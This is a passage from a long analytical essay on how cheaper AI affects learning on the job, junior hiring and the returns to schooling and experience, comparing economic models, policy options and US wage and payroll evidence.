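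Cheaper AI can widen the difference between the high-learning and low-learning economies. Senior people in the model also use AI to develop new products, which create new tasks for beginners. In the high-learning economy, this effect is stronger than automation, so cheaper AI increases learning. In the low-learning economy, automation is stronger, and cheaper AI can lead to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Machines then do all the entry-level work, and nobody learns on the job.

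In slides from summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues revised part of this account. In the April version, the same economy could end up in either position depending on what people expected. In the revised model, the outcome depends on the economy's initial skill level and the price of AI. A temporary loss of junior jobs could then have permanent effects if it reduced skill enough for the economy to settle at the lower level.

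The revised model also limits the case for intervention, because firms automate too much only when the price of AI is in a middle range. If AI is expensive, firms automate little. If it is cheap enough, even a government that fully accounted for lost learning would let machines do all the workers' tasks, so the loss of junior jobs would not by itself prove that firms had automated too much.

The April version proposes a tax and a subsidy at the same rate for cases in which firms do automate too much. The tax applies to profits from tasks that AI has taken over. The subsidy applies to spending on developing and maintaining new tasks, including spending on AI. Suppose a task brings in a profit of 50 if AI does it and 45 if people do it. Without a tax, the firm uses AI. With a 20% tax, it keeps only 40 of the profit from AI, so it is better off using people. If it also spends 100 on developing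 new products, the government refunds 20.

Afrouzi and colleagues argue against taxing all use of AI, because that would also discourage firms from using AI to create new work. But their proposal would be hard to administer. A software firm may use one AI subscription both to replace junior programmers and to design a new product, and it would have an incentive to report the spending as product design.

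### When nothing fails and output still falls

Each of the last three models includes something that stops beginners from paying for what they learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) remove these obstacles in *Immiserizing Automation*. In their model, people can borrow freely, firms compete for workers, and nobody's learning depends on what other firms do, yet automating junior work can still lower output in the long run.

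People in the model work for two periods, youth and later life. In the traditional sector they earn 1 in each period and need no experience. In the modern sector they must work as juniors before they can be seniors. People differ in how productive they are there, and someone's pay is their productivity multiplied by the wage for the job. If $\alpha$ is seniors' share of the sector's output before automation and $c$ is the cost of having a machine do one unit of junior work, the wages are

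$$w_J = \min\{c,\ 1-\alpha\}, \qquad w_S = \alpha\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{w_J}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Junior workers can't earn more than the machine costs. Senior workers earn more when junior work gets cheaper, because each has more of it to work with. The table uses a senior share of 0.6 and an interest factor of 1.5 between the two periods, or roughly 2% a year over twenty years. Lifetime value is the senior wage divided by 1.5, plus the junior wage.

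| Cost of automation | Junior wage | Senior wage | Sum of the two | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.11 |

When the cost falls from 0.40 to 0.36, juniors lose almost exactly what seniors gain. But people would rather have the money sooner, so the career is worth slightly less to someone starting out.

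Before automation, a person with a productivity of 2.1 chooses a modern career, because it is worth 2.1 × 0.80, or 1.68, compared with 1.67 in the traditional sector. After automation, the modern career is worth 1.66, so they switch, and their lifetime output falls from 2.1 to 2. Those who stay in the modern sector produce slightly more than before, because the two wages now add up to 1.004. If stayers have an average productivity of 3, total output falls if more than about one person switches for every nine who stay.

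The damage comes from automation that saves only a little money. In the example, when automation costs 0.10, a modern career is worth far more than before and attracts people. The example holds the interest rate fixed, but in the full model the rate changes as people borrow and save different amounts. Asriyan and colleagues show that output still falls in the full model when automation is only just worth adopting.

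Output rises at first, because the economy still has all its experienced workers and now has cheap machines too. It falls only a generation later, when those workers retire and fewer people are ready to replace them. Today's senior workers gain most because they receive the higher senior wage without having earned the lower junior one.

This is why Asriyan and colleagues call the outcome efficient, in the sense that no policy could prevent the fall in output without making someone worse off. Even so, everyone in a modern career is worse off in the long run than before this kind of automation. The researchers also find that automating senior work has the opposite effect. It brings pay forward to the junior years and makes careers that require experience more attractive.

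Their evidence comes from industrial robots in the United States. They measured how exposed each occupation was to robots, classified occupations as junior or senior by their workers' experience, and compared industries using census and survey data. Robots had mainly taken over junior tasks. Industries where this was most true lost more jobs, their workforces aged more, and pay rose more steeply with age.

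All three patterns fit the model, but the ageing is weak evidence on its own. An industry that is shrinking for any reason hires fewer young people, so its workforce gets older. The steeper rise in pay is stronger evidence because, in the model, it is what discourages beginners. However, robots mostly replaced manual work, and young people who avoid factory jobs may respond differently to a change in lawyers' pay.

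Asriyan and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of robots on the whole economy since 1980, assuming that people who leave the modern sector drop out of paid work. For realistic cost savings, robots raised total output, counting the value of what people do outside paid work. But so many people left paid work that robots hardly raised gross domestic product. So even with robots, the estimate was a much smaller gain rather than the fall in output that the theory allows.

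### What governments could do

The four models recommend different policies because they locate the problem in different places.

| Model | What goes wrong | Policies that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Beginners can't pay in money or commit to paying later | Loans, grants, agreements to work for lower pay after training |
| Ide | The best experts don't receive the full value of their teaching | Subsidies for hiring beginners, lower minimum wages for the young, taxes on entry-level automation |
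| Afrouzi and colleagues | Neither firms nor workers count the effect on everyone else's learning | A tax on automation profits and a subsidy for creating new tasks |
| Asriyan and colleagues | No market failure | Redistribution from those who gain to those who lose |

A government loan could let a beginner pay a firm for training and repay the money out of later earnings through the tax system. This would help a lot in the first two models, where the obstacle is a lack of money. It would help little in the third, because one worker with a loan still can't persuade a firm to keep a task that a hundred people learn from. It would also help little in the fourth, where beginners can already borrow as much as they want.

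A subsidy for junior jobs has a different weakness. In Ide's model, every beginner already has a job, but too few of them work with the best experts. A payment for any junior post could create more posts at firms with little to teach. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs on the condition that firms provide certified training that develops judgment. But tacit knowledge is difficult to certify, because the problem in Ide's model arises from outsiders being unable to check whether an expert has passed it on.

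Garicano also suggests that firms in an industry could share the cost of training. If enough firms joined, this would address the problem that Afrouzi and colleagues describe, because the group as a whole would benefit from a more skilled industry. But each firm would still be better off staying out and hiring the people the others had trained.

Rayo worries that paying firms to train is expensive for taxpayers and that long commitments are a burden on trainees. According to Kellogg Insight, it might be more reasonable for universities to teach broad principles, so that graduates can do more than AI on their first day. This would save firms the cost of the first lessons. But in the simple version of Garicano and Rayo's model, the firm already gives those lessons for free and makes its money from what it teaches afterwards. Better graduates would widen the gap between AI and a fully trained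 expert only if they also became better experts.

The models disagree most about taxing entry-level automation. Ide lists it as one option when a technology does more harm than good. Afrouzi and colleagues would accept such a tax only if it spared AI that creates new work. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, the tax could keep long-run output higher while making today's experienced workers worse off.

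The right policy also depends on whether beginners learn from junior work. For Garicano and Rayo, the work can be purely a way to pay for training, so a grant can replace it with no loss of learning. For Afrouzi and colleagues, beginners learn by doing the work, so someone who receives a grant but never does it learns nothing. A hospital could test this by relieving some new doctors of paperwork and others of routine examinations, with the same pay and supervision, and comparing how well they diagnose patients two years later. If only the doctors relieved of examinations fell behind, the hospital could safely leave the paperwork to AI.

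### Could AI create new work to learn from?

Optimists reply that AI will create new junior tasks to replace the old ones. Ide gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over arithmetic that clerks had done by hand. Spreadsheets made calculation so cheap that firms wanted far more of it, and junior analysts began preparing data and checking complicated formulas. Ide also cites an estimate that 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles introduced since 1940.

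Ide's model supports this reply if the new tasks go to beginners. In the earlier illustration, automation reduced the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Suppose a new technology instead raises it to 2.2 by creating tasks at which novices are twice as productive as machines are at the tasks they replace. Output immediately rises by 24%, less than the 68% from automation. But growth per generation increases from 30% to 48%, because more beginners work with the best experts and good practice spreads faster.

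Ide assumes that machines can't do the new tasks. That was true of spreadsheets, which couldn't check whether their own formulas made sense, but AI may be able to do a new task as soon as somebody can describe it. In Afrouzi and colleagues' revised model, the creation of new tasks outweighs automation while AI is still fairly expensive, and the reverse is true once AI is very cheap. Spreadsheets and other past technologies may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of cheaper AI.

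New work must also be suitable for people without experience. Supervising AI agents is new work, but a firm may want someone who has already spent years learning to spot their mistakes. In Garicano and Rayo's model, a task helps a beginner pay for training only if the beginner does it better than AI. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, new tasks for juniors would raise early-career pay and attract entrants, while new tasks for seniors would shift more of the pay to later in life.

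Afrouzi and colleagues cite research showing that firms that invested heavily in AI grew mainly by developing new products rather than by replacing workers. That research covers the 2010s, before AI could draft a contract or write a program, and new products don't necessarily create jobs for beginners. A more direct test would track the new kinds of job at such firms and record how many of those jobs go to people in their first years of work.

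## Have the returns to schooling and experience changed since 2022?

If AI does the work that beginners used to do, pay should rise more steeply in the first years of a career. If AI supplies what people learn at school, an extra year of school should add less to pay. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who proposed that AI makes codified knowledge less scarce, found both changes in American survey data on wages up to June 2026. The two results have different weaknesses, and at least one other study of the same survey reached the opposite conclusion about education. "Specific" skill here means skill tied to a technology, such as routines people built around the tools they used before generative AI.

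### What the model predicts

In the model, a worker's pay depends on both codified and tacit knowledge:

$$w = a\,\bigl[\alpha (E+M)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,T^{\rho}\bigr]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $E$ is the worker's codified knowledge from school, $M$ is what AI adds to it, $T$ is tacit knowledge, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on codified knowledge. The term $a$ covers anything that changes pay for everyone in the occupation. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one kind of knowledge can replace the other. The two are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case more codified knowledge raises tacit knowledge's share of output.

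The return to schooling is then

$$r_S = \lambda \times \theta_Z \times \frac{E}{E+M}$$

where $\lambda$ is the proportion that a year of school adds to $E$, and $\theta_Z$ is codified knowledge's share of output. AI shrinks the last fraction. Suppose one worker has 10 units of codified knowledge and a colleague has 12, a lead of 20%. If AI gives each of them another 10, they have 20 and 22, and the lead is 10%.

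If the two kinds of knowledge are substitutes, $\theta_Z$ rises, but this offsets only part of the fall in the return to schooling. When total codified knowledge grows by 1%, the fraction falls by 1%, while $\theta_Z$ changes by $\rho\,\theta_T$ per cent, where $\theta_T$ is tacit knowledge's share. Since $\rho$ and $\theta_T$ are both below one, the return to schooling falls whatever the elasticity of substitution.

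The return to experience is $\theta_T$ times $g$, the proportion that a year of practice adds to tacit knowledge. AI adds no tacit knowledge in this model, so this return can rise only if $\theta_T$ rises, which happens only if codified and tacit knowledge are complements. The table shows the effect of AI adding 10% to a worker's codified knowledge. It assumes that codified knowledge starts with a 60% share of output, that a year of school adds 12.5% to codified knowledge, and that a year of practice adds 5% to tacit knowledge.

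| | Return to schooling | Return to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7.5% | 2.00% |
| After AI, complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 6.6% | 2.12% |
| After AI, neither ($\sigma = 1$) | 6.8% | 2.00% |
| After AI, substitutes ($\sigma = 2$) | 6.9% | 1.94% |

Complementarity alone would raise the return to experience at every age. To allow for a late-career fall, Levy Yeyati and colleagues add a stock of old routines, $q(X)$, that grows with years of experience, $X$. AI destroys a fraction $\Omega$ of its value:

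$$r_X = \theta_T\, g(X) - \Omega\, q'(X)$$

Suppose AI raises $\theta_T$ from 0.40 to 0.42 and reduces the pay people gain from the routines they learn in each year of work by 0.14 log points. Someone three years into a career, who adds 20% to their tacit knowledge in a year, gains 0.40 log points from the first change, for a net gain of 0.26. Someone with 25 years of experience may add only 1% a year, so they gain 0.02 from the first change and have a net loss of 0.12.

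### Comparing returns instead of wages

The data come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had usable wages for 655,919 people aged 16 to 64, from January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations with an AI exposure index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the most exposed quarter with the least exposed quarter. The most exposed quarter includes software developers, accountants, secretaries and lawyers, and the least exposed includes truck drivers, cleaners and waiters. The main estimates use the 315,930 people in these two groups.

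Many things can move average pay in an occupation, so they compared changes in the returns to schooling and experience. They estimated a version of Mincer's equation that allows each group to have different returns before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Return to a year of schooling, in log points | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 7.48 | 6.94 | −0.54 |
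| Least exposed occupations | 1.70 | 1.71 | +0.01 |

The difference between the two changes is −0.55, about 7% of the original return in exposed occupations. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to −0.9.

These returns are lower than the 11.7 log points that McLaughlin estimated for American workers in 2017, because they compare people within the same occupation and so leave out one of the main benefits of a degree, entry to a better-paid occupation. When occupation is not held fixed, the earlier return in exposed jobs is between 11.5 and 11.9 log points and falls by between 0.34 and 0.49 log points, but those estimates are less certain.

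The return to experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years out of school, hardly changed for those fifteen years out, and fell by 0.12 log points for those twenty-five years out. The change turns from positive to negative at 18.1 years.

### What the estimates mean for pay

Before ChatGPT, someone with 16 years of schooling in an exposed occupation earned about 35% (30 log points) more than an otherwise similar colleague with 12. A fall of 0.55 log points in the return to each of those four extra years narrows the gap by 2.2 log points, which leaves the better-educated colleague earning about 32% more.

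A lower return to experience at 25 years means that the twenty-sixth year adds less to pay than it used to. A veteran's lead over a newcomer is the sum of the returns to every year so far, so the veteran hasn't necessarily lost ground. The last column below gives this sum, which is calculated from the published estimates and relies on the simple curve that Levy Yeyati and colleagues fitted.

| Years of experience | Change in return to one more year (log points) | Change in lead over a newcomer (log points) |
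|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 |
| 10 | +0.14 | +2.3 |
| 18 | 0 | +2.8 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 |
| 36 | −0.31 | +0.1 |

The pay lead over newcomers has grown most for people about 18 years into their careers, and it is no larger than before only for those with about 36 years or more. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the profile as rotating in favour of less experienced workers, but the least experienced have fallen further behind almost everyone else.

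Mid-career pay didn't necessarily rise with these leads. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that someone with 16 years of school and 15 of experience in an exposed occupation earns 3.2 log points less than if their pay had kept pace with the least exposed occupations. Combining that estimate with the two returns gives the following changes in pay, in log points.

| | 12 years of school | 16 years of school |
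|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | −3.7 | −5.9 |
| 18 years of experience | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| 36 years of experience | −3.6 | −5.8 |

On this calculation, everyone in the table loses relative to people in unexposed jobs, and the mid-career worker gains relative to the newcomer only because the newcomer loses more. Judgment may have become more valuable, as in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' model, while something else lowered pay across the occupation. Or AI may have made beginners' work cheaper, as in Asriyan and colleagues' model, without changing the value of tacit knowledge. We can't distinguish between these explanations from wages alone.

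The results count against some other accounts. Rosen expected beginners who foresee obsolescence to choose jobs that pay more and teach less, which would raise starting pay. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable most. If years of experience are a proxy for knowledge, that would have flattened the early part of the experience-earnings profile. AI that works alone fits the early-career result better.

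Evidence on pay by seniority supports the idea that junior work has become cheaper. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used online career profiles and job advertisements to study starting pay in knowledge-intensive industries. Within the same firms, they compared occupations near the top of the range of exposure to generative AI with those near the bottom. By 2026, greater exposure was associated with a 7.5% fall in pay for junior positions and a 3.2% fall for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. Pay for junior positions fell even for workers over 40, so the kind of work seems to matter more than the worker's age.

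Azar and colleagues found no significant fall among older people in senior positions, which is a reason to doubt that long experience has lost value in general. But the two studies measure slightly different things, since someone with 25 years of experience may hold a junior post.

They also found that direct moves between jobs fell by more than a quarter in exposed occupations. In Becker's theory, a worker gets the full value of a general skill because rival firms bid for it. If fewer firms are bidding, pay can fall even when the worker's output doesn't.

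A comparison between occupations gives more support to the role of tacit knowledge. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 American occupations. The premium for experience is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. Each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with wage growth after 2022 that was 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no premium, but 0.2 points higher in those with some of the highest premiums. Lawyers differ from cooks in much besides tacit knowledge, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Davis also found no overall link between exposure and wage growth, unlike Azar and colleagues, who looked only at knowledge-intensive industries.

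### Did AI cause the change?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues reran their analysis in many ways. The table gives the most informative results, in log points.

| Version of the analysis | Return to schooling | Return to experience at 3 years | Return to experience at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Pretend that ChatGPT came out in January 2020 | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
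| Leave out computer and mathematical occupations | −0.49 | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Compare the two least exposed quarters | −0.49 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Rank jobs by tasks that language models can speed up | −0.42 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Rank jobs by the index's language-modelling part only | −0.14 | +0.33 | −0.10 |

The second and third rows make the results more credible. The method shows no effect at the start of the pandemic, and the layoffs at technology firms in late 2022 don't explain the results.

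The fourth row casts the most doubt on the schooling result. It compares two groups of occupations that AI should barely have affected, yet the return to schooling fell almost as much as in the main comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reply that the gap there was already narrowing before ChatGPT, whereas in the main comparison it was steady for four years and then narrowed. That is a fair defence, but it also means that something other than AI can lower the return to schooling by half a log point.

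The fall in the return to schooling also does not grow steadily with exposure. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, the return fell by 0.47, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.61 log points in the other four fifths, in order of rising exposure. If AI were the whole explanation, the second fifth should have changed much less than the most exposed one. The early-career experience effect is closer to the expected pattern, at 0.09, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.25 across the same four fifths.

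The schooling effect was also uneven over time, at −0.91, −0.35, −0.12 and −1.01 in the four periods after the release. It was large in the first year, when few firms had reorganised around AI, and close to zero in the third, when the tools were better and more people used them. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.65, so chance may explain much of the variation. The early-career experience effect stayed between 0.26 and 0.36 throughout. The late-career effect was always negative, but there are signs that this part of the profile was already shifting before 2022.

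The last two rows of the table show that the results depend heavily on how exposure is measured. Ranking jobs by the index's language-modelling part nearly eliminates the schooling effect, even though a theory about codified knowledge should work best for language models. That part of the index gives most weight to hearing, speaking clearly and expressing ideas aloud, so it may pick out jobs that involve a lot of talking rather than jobs that rely on textbook knowledge. The task-based ranking, from a 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues, is closer to what ChatGPT does. It supports the fall in the return to schooling but not the early rise in the return to experience.

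The exact crossing point is also uncertain. It ranges from 13.4 to 19.3 years with more flexible curves, one of which shows almost no change at 25 years and a clear fall only after 30. The curves have the same broad shape, but the age at which a veteran's lead returns to its old size could differ by several years from the 36 calculated above.

Research in China finds a similar pattern for schooling. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the wage gain associated with AI exposure shrinks as education rises. But less educated workers in exposed jobs gained in Beijing, whereas the American estimates imply that similar workers lost a little.

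### Pay that the survey doesn't record

To protect privacy, the survey hides the exact pay of the highest earners, which is called top-coding. Top-coding affects 11.5% of people in the most exposed occupations and 0.7% in the least exposed. Until March 2023, the Census Bureau recorded anyone above the limit as earning $2,884.61 a week. In April 2023 it began replacing that figure with the average pay of the top 3% of earners, so recorded pay at the top jumped a few months after ChatGPT came out.

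That jump can make the measured return to schooling rise even if the true return hasn't changed. In exposed occupations, the survey top-codes 19% of people with postgraduate degrees and under 3% of those who stopped at high school. Suppose the new rule adds 40 log points to each top-coded wage. Average recorded pay would rise by 7.7 log points for people with postgraduate degrees and 1.0 for those who stopped at high school. Spread over about six years of extra schooling, the 6.7-point difference would look like an increase of 1.1 log points in the return to each year, twice the size of the fall that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report.

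They avoid this by treating a top-coded wage as "at least this much" and estimating the rest by assuming that the logarithm of wages follows a bell curve. When they treated the new Census averages as actual wages, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. This version probably understates the fall, because a few very high salaries pull the average above what a typical top earner makes. A better test keeps the rule constant by applying the old limit to every month from 2018 to 2026. The fall is then 0.53 log points, or 0.40 or 0.45 with lower limits.

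Top-coding may also explain much of the conflict with a 2026 working paper by Absawy of Reichman University. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Absawy combined the same survey with a measure of AI exposure and found that the education premium rose. They note that their own study treats top-coded pay as unknown under both rules and estimates schooling and experience together. When they take top-coded pay at face value instead, they find almost no change rather than a clear fall, but still no rise, so the two studies must differ in other ways too. For example, Absawy may have captured the value of a degree as a way into better occupations, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues leave out of their main estimate.

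Applying the same limit on recorded pay in every year removes the effect of the rule change, but pay above the limit is still missing. If AI lets the best lawyers and consultants serve many more clients, as in Rosen's theory of superstars, their gains will be above the limit. The return to schooling could then be falling for most exposed workers while rising for a small group whose full pay the survey doesn't show.

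### Changes in who has the jobs

Average pay also changes when the mix of workers changes. Suppose half the non-graduates in an occupation earn 30 thousand and half earn 40 thousand, while graduates earn 45 thousand. Graduates then earn 29% more than the non-graduate average of 35 thousand. If the lower-paid non-graduates lose their jobs, that average rises to 40 thousand and graduates earn only 12.5% more, even though pay hasn't changed for anyone still employed.

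Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that employment in exposed occupations fell among young people without a degree and grew among graduates aged 30 to 49. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found no significant change in average schooling in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones, and average age rose by only 0.3 years. These checks limit how large the problem can be, but they can't show whether the people who left were unusually low paid for their education.

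The direction of the bias in the estimated return to experience depends on how firms cut junior jobs. If they hire fewer beginners and pick only the best, the average newcomer becomes more able. That would raise starting pay and make pay rise less steeply with experience, so estimates would understate the rise in the early return to experience. If firms hire as before but then let weaker juniors go, the workers who remain after three or four years are more able on average, and pay rises more steeply with experience even if the value of experience hasn't changed.

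### Schooling as a signal

A degree may raise pay without teaching anything useful. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that this can happen if employers can't see ability directly and able people find it easier to get through school. Suppose able people produce 60 thousand a year and others produce 40 thousand. The effort and fees of getting a degree are equivalent to 10 thousand a year for able people and 25 thousand for others. If firms pay graduates 60 thousand and everyone else 40 thousand, a degree raises pay by 20 thousand, so only able people find it worth getting. Firms are then right to pay graduates more, even though school hasn't raised anyone's output.

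AI could weaken such a signal. If it cut the cost of a degree for less able people from 25 to 15, they would enrol too, and employers could no longer tell the two groups apart. Some evidence suggests this has begun with grades. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, compares courses at an Israeli university where AI was more useful with courses where it was less useful. After ChatGPT appeared, grades in the courses where it was more useful rose, especially for weaker students, and bunched closer together, which makes them less informative to employers.

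This can't explain much of the American result so far. Most people in the survey finished their education before ChatGPT was released, and one of the largest falls came in its first year, when hardly anyone with AI-assisted grades had entered the labour market.

Two other versions of the argument are harder to dismiss. AI might help firms assess people's abilities more quickly, so that they rely less on degrees. Or a degree might signal ability as well as before, but ability might earn less because AI helps weaker workers keep up, as it did for less educated adults in the Argentine experiment. In either case, the return to schooling would fall even if codified knowledge kept its value. The cause matters to a government deciding whether to pay for schooling, even if graduates take the same pay cut, because society loses less when degrees become a weaker signal than when knowledge becomes obsolete.

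Employers learn about people as they work, so a degree should matter most as a signal at the start of a career. If signalling explains the fall in the return to schooling, the return should have dropped more for new workers than for experienced ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues can't test this because their equation assumes the return changed by the same amount for everyone in exposed occupations.

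### What a year of school leaves out

Measuring schooling in years treats an engineering degree and a literature degree as the same amount of skill, but graduates' losses appear to vary a great deal by subject. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects start out with earnings 13% lower and employment 5 percentage points lower. Part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. A study that compares people within the same occupation would miss much of that loss.

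The measure of experience, years since leaving school, is just as rough. A new accountant aged 40 counts as having about two decades of experience. So the estimates can't show whether the late-career fall comes from outdated routines, as assumed in the model, or from something else that goes with age, such as slower adoption of new tools.

The return to skill looks different when skill is measured by tests instead of years of school. Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2026) found that Israelis in jobs that AI is expected to replace have stronger foundational skills and higher pay than other workers, but that each extra unit of those skills was worth about the same in both kinds of job. In the American data, a year of school was worth more than four times as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs, even before ChatGPT. The two countries may simply differ, but years of school may also reflect specialised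 knowledge, credentials or family background that tests of basic skills don't measure. The Israeli study compares occupations, so it can't show whether the return to foundational skills has changed.

### The premium had stopped rising before ChatGPT

The wage premium for American graduates rose for decades, but Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, shows that it has been flat since 2015. Economists usually explain its path as a race between the demand for graduates, which technology raises, and their supply:

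$$\ln\frac{w_C}{w_H} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(D - \ln\frac{L_C}{L_H}\right)$$

Here $w_C/w_H$ is the pay of college graduates relative to high-school graduates, $L_C/L_H$ is their relative number, $D$ is relative demand and $\epsilon$ measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If $\epsilon$ is 1.5 and the relative number of college graduates grows by 3% a year, their pay premium falls by 2 log points a year if relative demand stays the same.

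This simple model accounts for most of the changes in the premium from the nineteenth century to about 2015. But it predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than Katz observes, which suggests that demand for graduates had begun to grow more slowly before generative AI could have had much effect. Yearly figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years* are consistent with this slowdown. The premium was 0.519 in 2015 and 0.521 in 2022, then fell to 0.510 in 2023.

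Some explanations don't involve AI. Leila Bengali, quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, dates the stagnation to 2000 and warns against attributing it to AI. In this account, recent technology favours graduates less strongly than before, so firms can use more workers with only a high-school education. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, find that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and less skilled workers as the technologies age. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s, which in their model makes the college premium start to fall in the 2010s. If generative AI followed the same pattern, it would at first raise demand for graduates, the opposite of what Levy Yeyati and colleagues find in exposed occupations.

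The college wage premium had been flat but has apparently declined since 2022. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports another study by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, in which the premium falls from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. They estimate that the current decline in relative demand for graduates is the longest since 1914. They link about 28% of the fall in the premium to slower wage growth in AI-exposed occupations, where graduates are concentrated, but they don't claim that AI caused it. The post expresses doubt that it did.

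That 28% is about 1.4 log points and reflects differences between occupations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimates imply a narrowing of 2.2 log points within occupations, so the two can be roughly added. The 2.2 applies only to graduates in the most exposed quarter of occupations, but even if it applied to every graduate in the country, the total would be 3.6 of the 5.1 log points by which the premium fell. More than a quarter of the decline would still have some other cause.

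## Are employers hiring fewer beginners because of AI?

Pay surveys leave out the people employers decide not to hire. Suppose a junior analyst does work worth $50,000 a year and costs a firm $45,000, and AI then lowers the value of that work to $40,000. The firm could keep hiring junior analysts if starting pay fell to $40,000, but if pay stays at $45,000, the firm stops hiring them and wage data show no change, even though their work is worth a fifth less.

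Firms also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Suppose a firm hires 25 graduates a year and each counts as a young worker for four years, so it has 100 young workers. If it cuts its intake to 20 a year, it has 95 after one year, 90 after two, 85 after three and 80 after four. The number falls for four years after a single cut in hiring, even though the firm dismisses nobody.

A fall in junior jobs could have causes other than AI replacing what beginners know. In Becker's theory, firms try to keep workers with firm-specific skills when business is poor, so any slowdown hurts newcomers most. Experienced applicants from other firms are a useful comparison because they also lack skills specific to the hiring firm. If firms still hire them but turn beginners away, AI may be replacing the general, codified knowledge that beginners bring from school. Firms that turn away both groups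 are probably just hiring less.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and compared the two most exposed fifths with the other three. The table applies their growth rates to 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

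| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had also grown by 10%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

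The November 2025 version of the paper reported a 16% decline, but that figure adjusted for changes at each firm, so it measured something different. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points. The firm-adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they were sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs relative to other jobs, but young people already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Firms still hired at least enough older workers in exposed jobs to replace those who left, which suggests that the problem is partly what beginners can do. But according to The Economist, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements for senior posts in exposed occupations fell as sharply as those for junior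 ones, and that the fall began before ChatGPT's release.

### Where AI does the work and where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its chatbot, Claude. For each occupation, they measured how often people hand Claude a whole task (automation) and how often they work on it with Claude (augmentation). When they accounted for both kinds of use and total use together, only automation was associated with significantly lower employment among young people. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25 and 4% lower at 26 to 30, with little difference at older ages. More augmentation had no clear association with employment among young people, but was associated with about 2% higher employment growth at ages 41 to 49.

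A general slowdown in office work does not easily explain this pattern. But the pattern comes from comparing occupations, and people may hand whole tasks to AI most often in occupations whose work was already simple enough for firms to cut. Claude's users are also not a random sample of workers.

Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that require more codified knowledge, while employment of experienced people grew faster in those that require more tacit knowledge. This fits the model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, in which AI supplies codified knowledge and makes judgment more valuable. However, the measure of codified knowledge relies heavily on how much education a job requires. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the link between codified knowledge and young people's employment is no longer significant, but the link between tacit knowledge and experienced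 people's employment remains.

Base pay changed much less than employment. Among young people starting new jobs, real pay had no clear link with AI exposure, but Azar and colleagues found that starting pay for exposed junior positions had fallen in knowledge-intensive industries. The payroll records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, so they could understate a pay cut. They also cover a wider range of industries than Azar and colleagues' finding.

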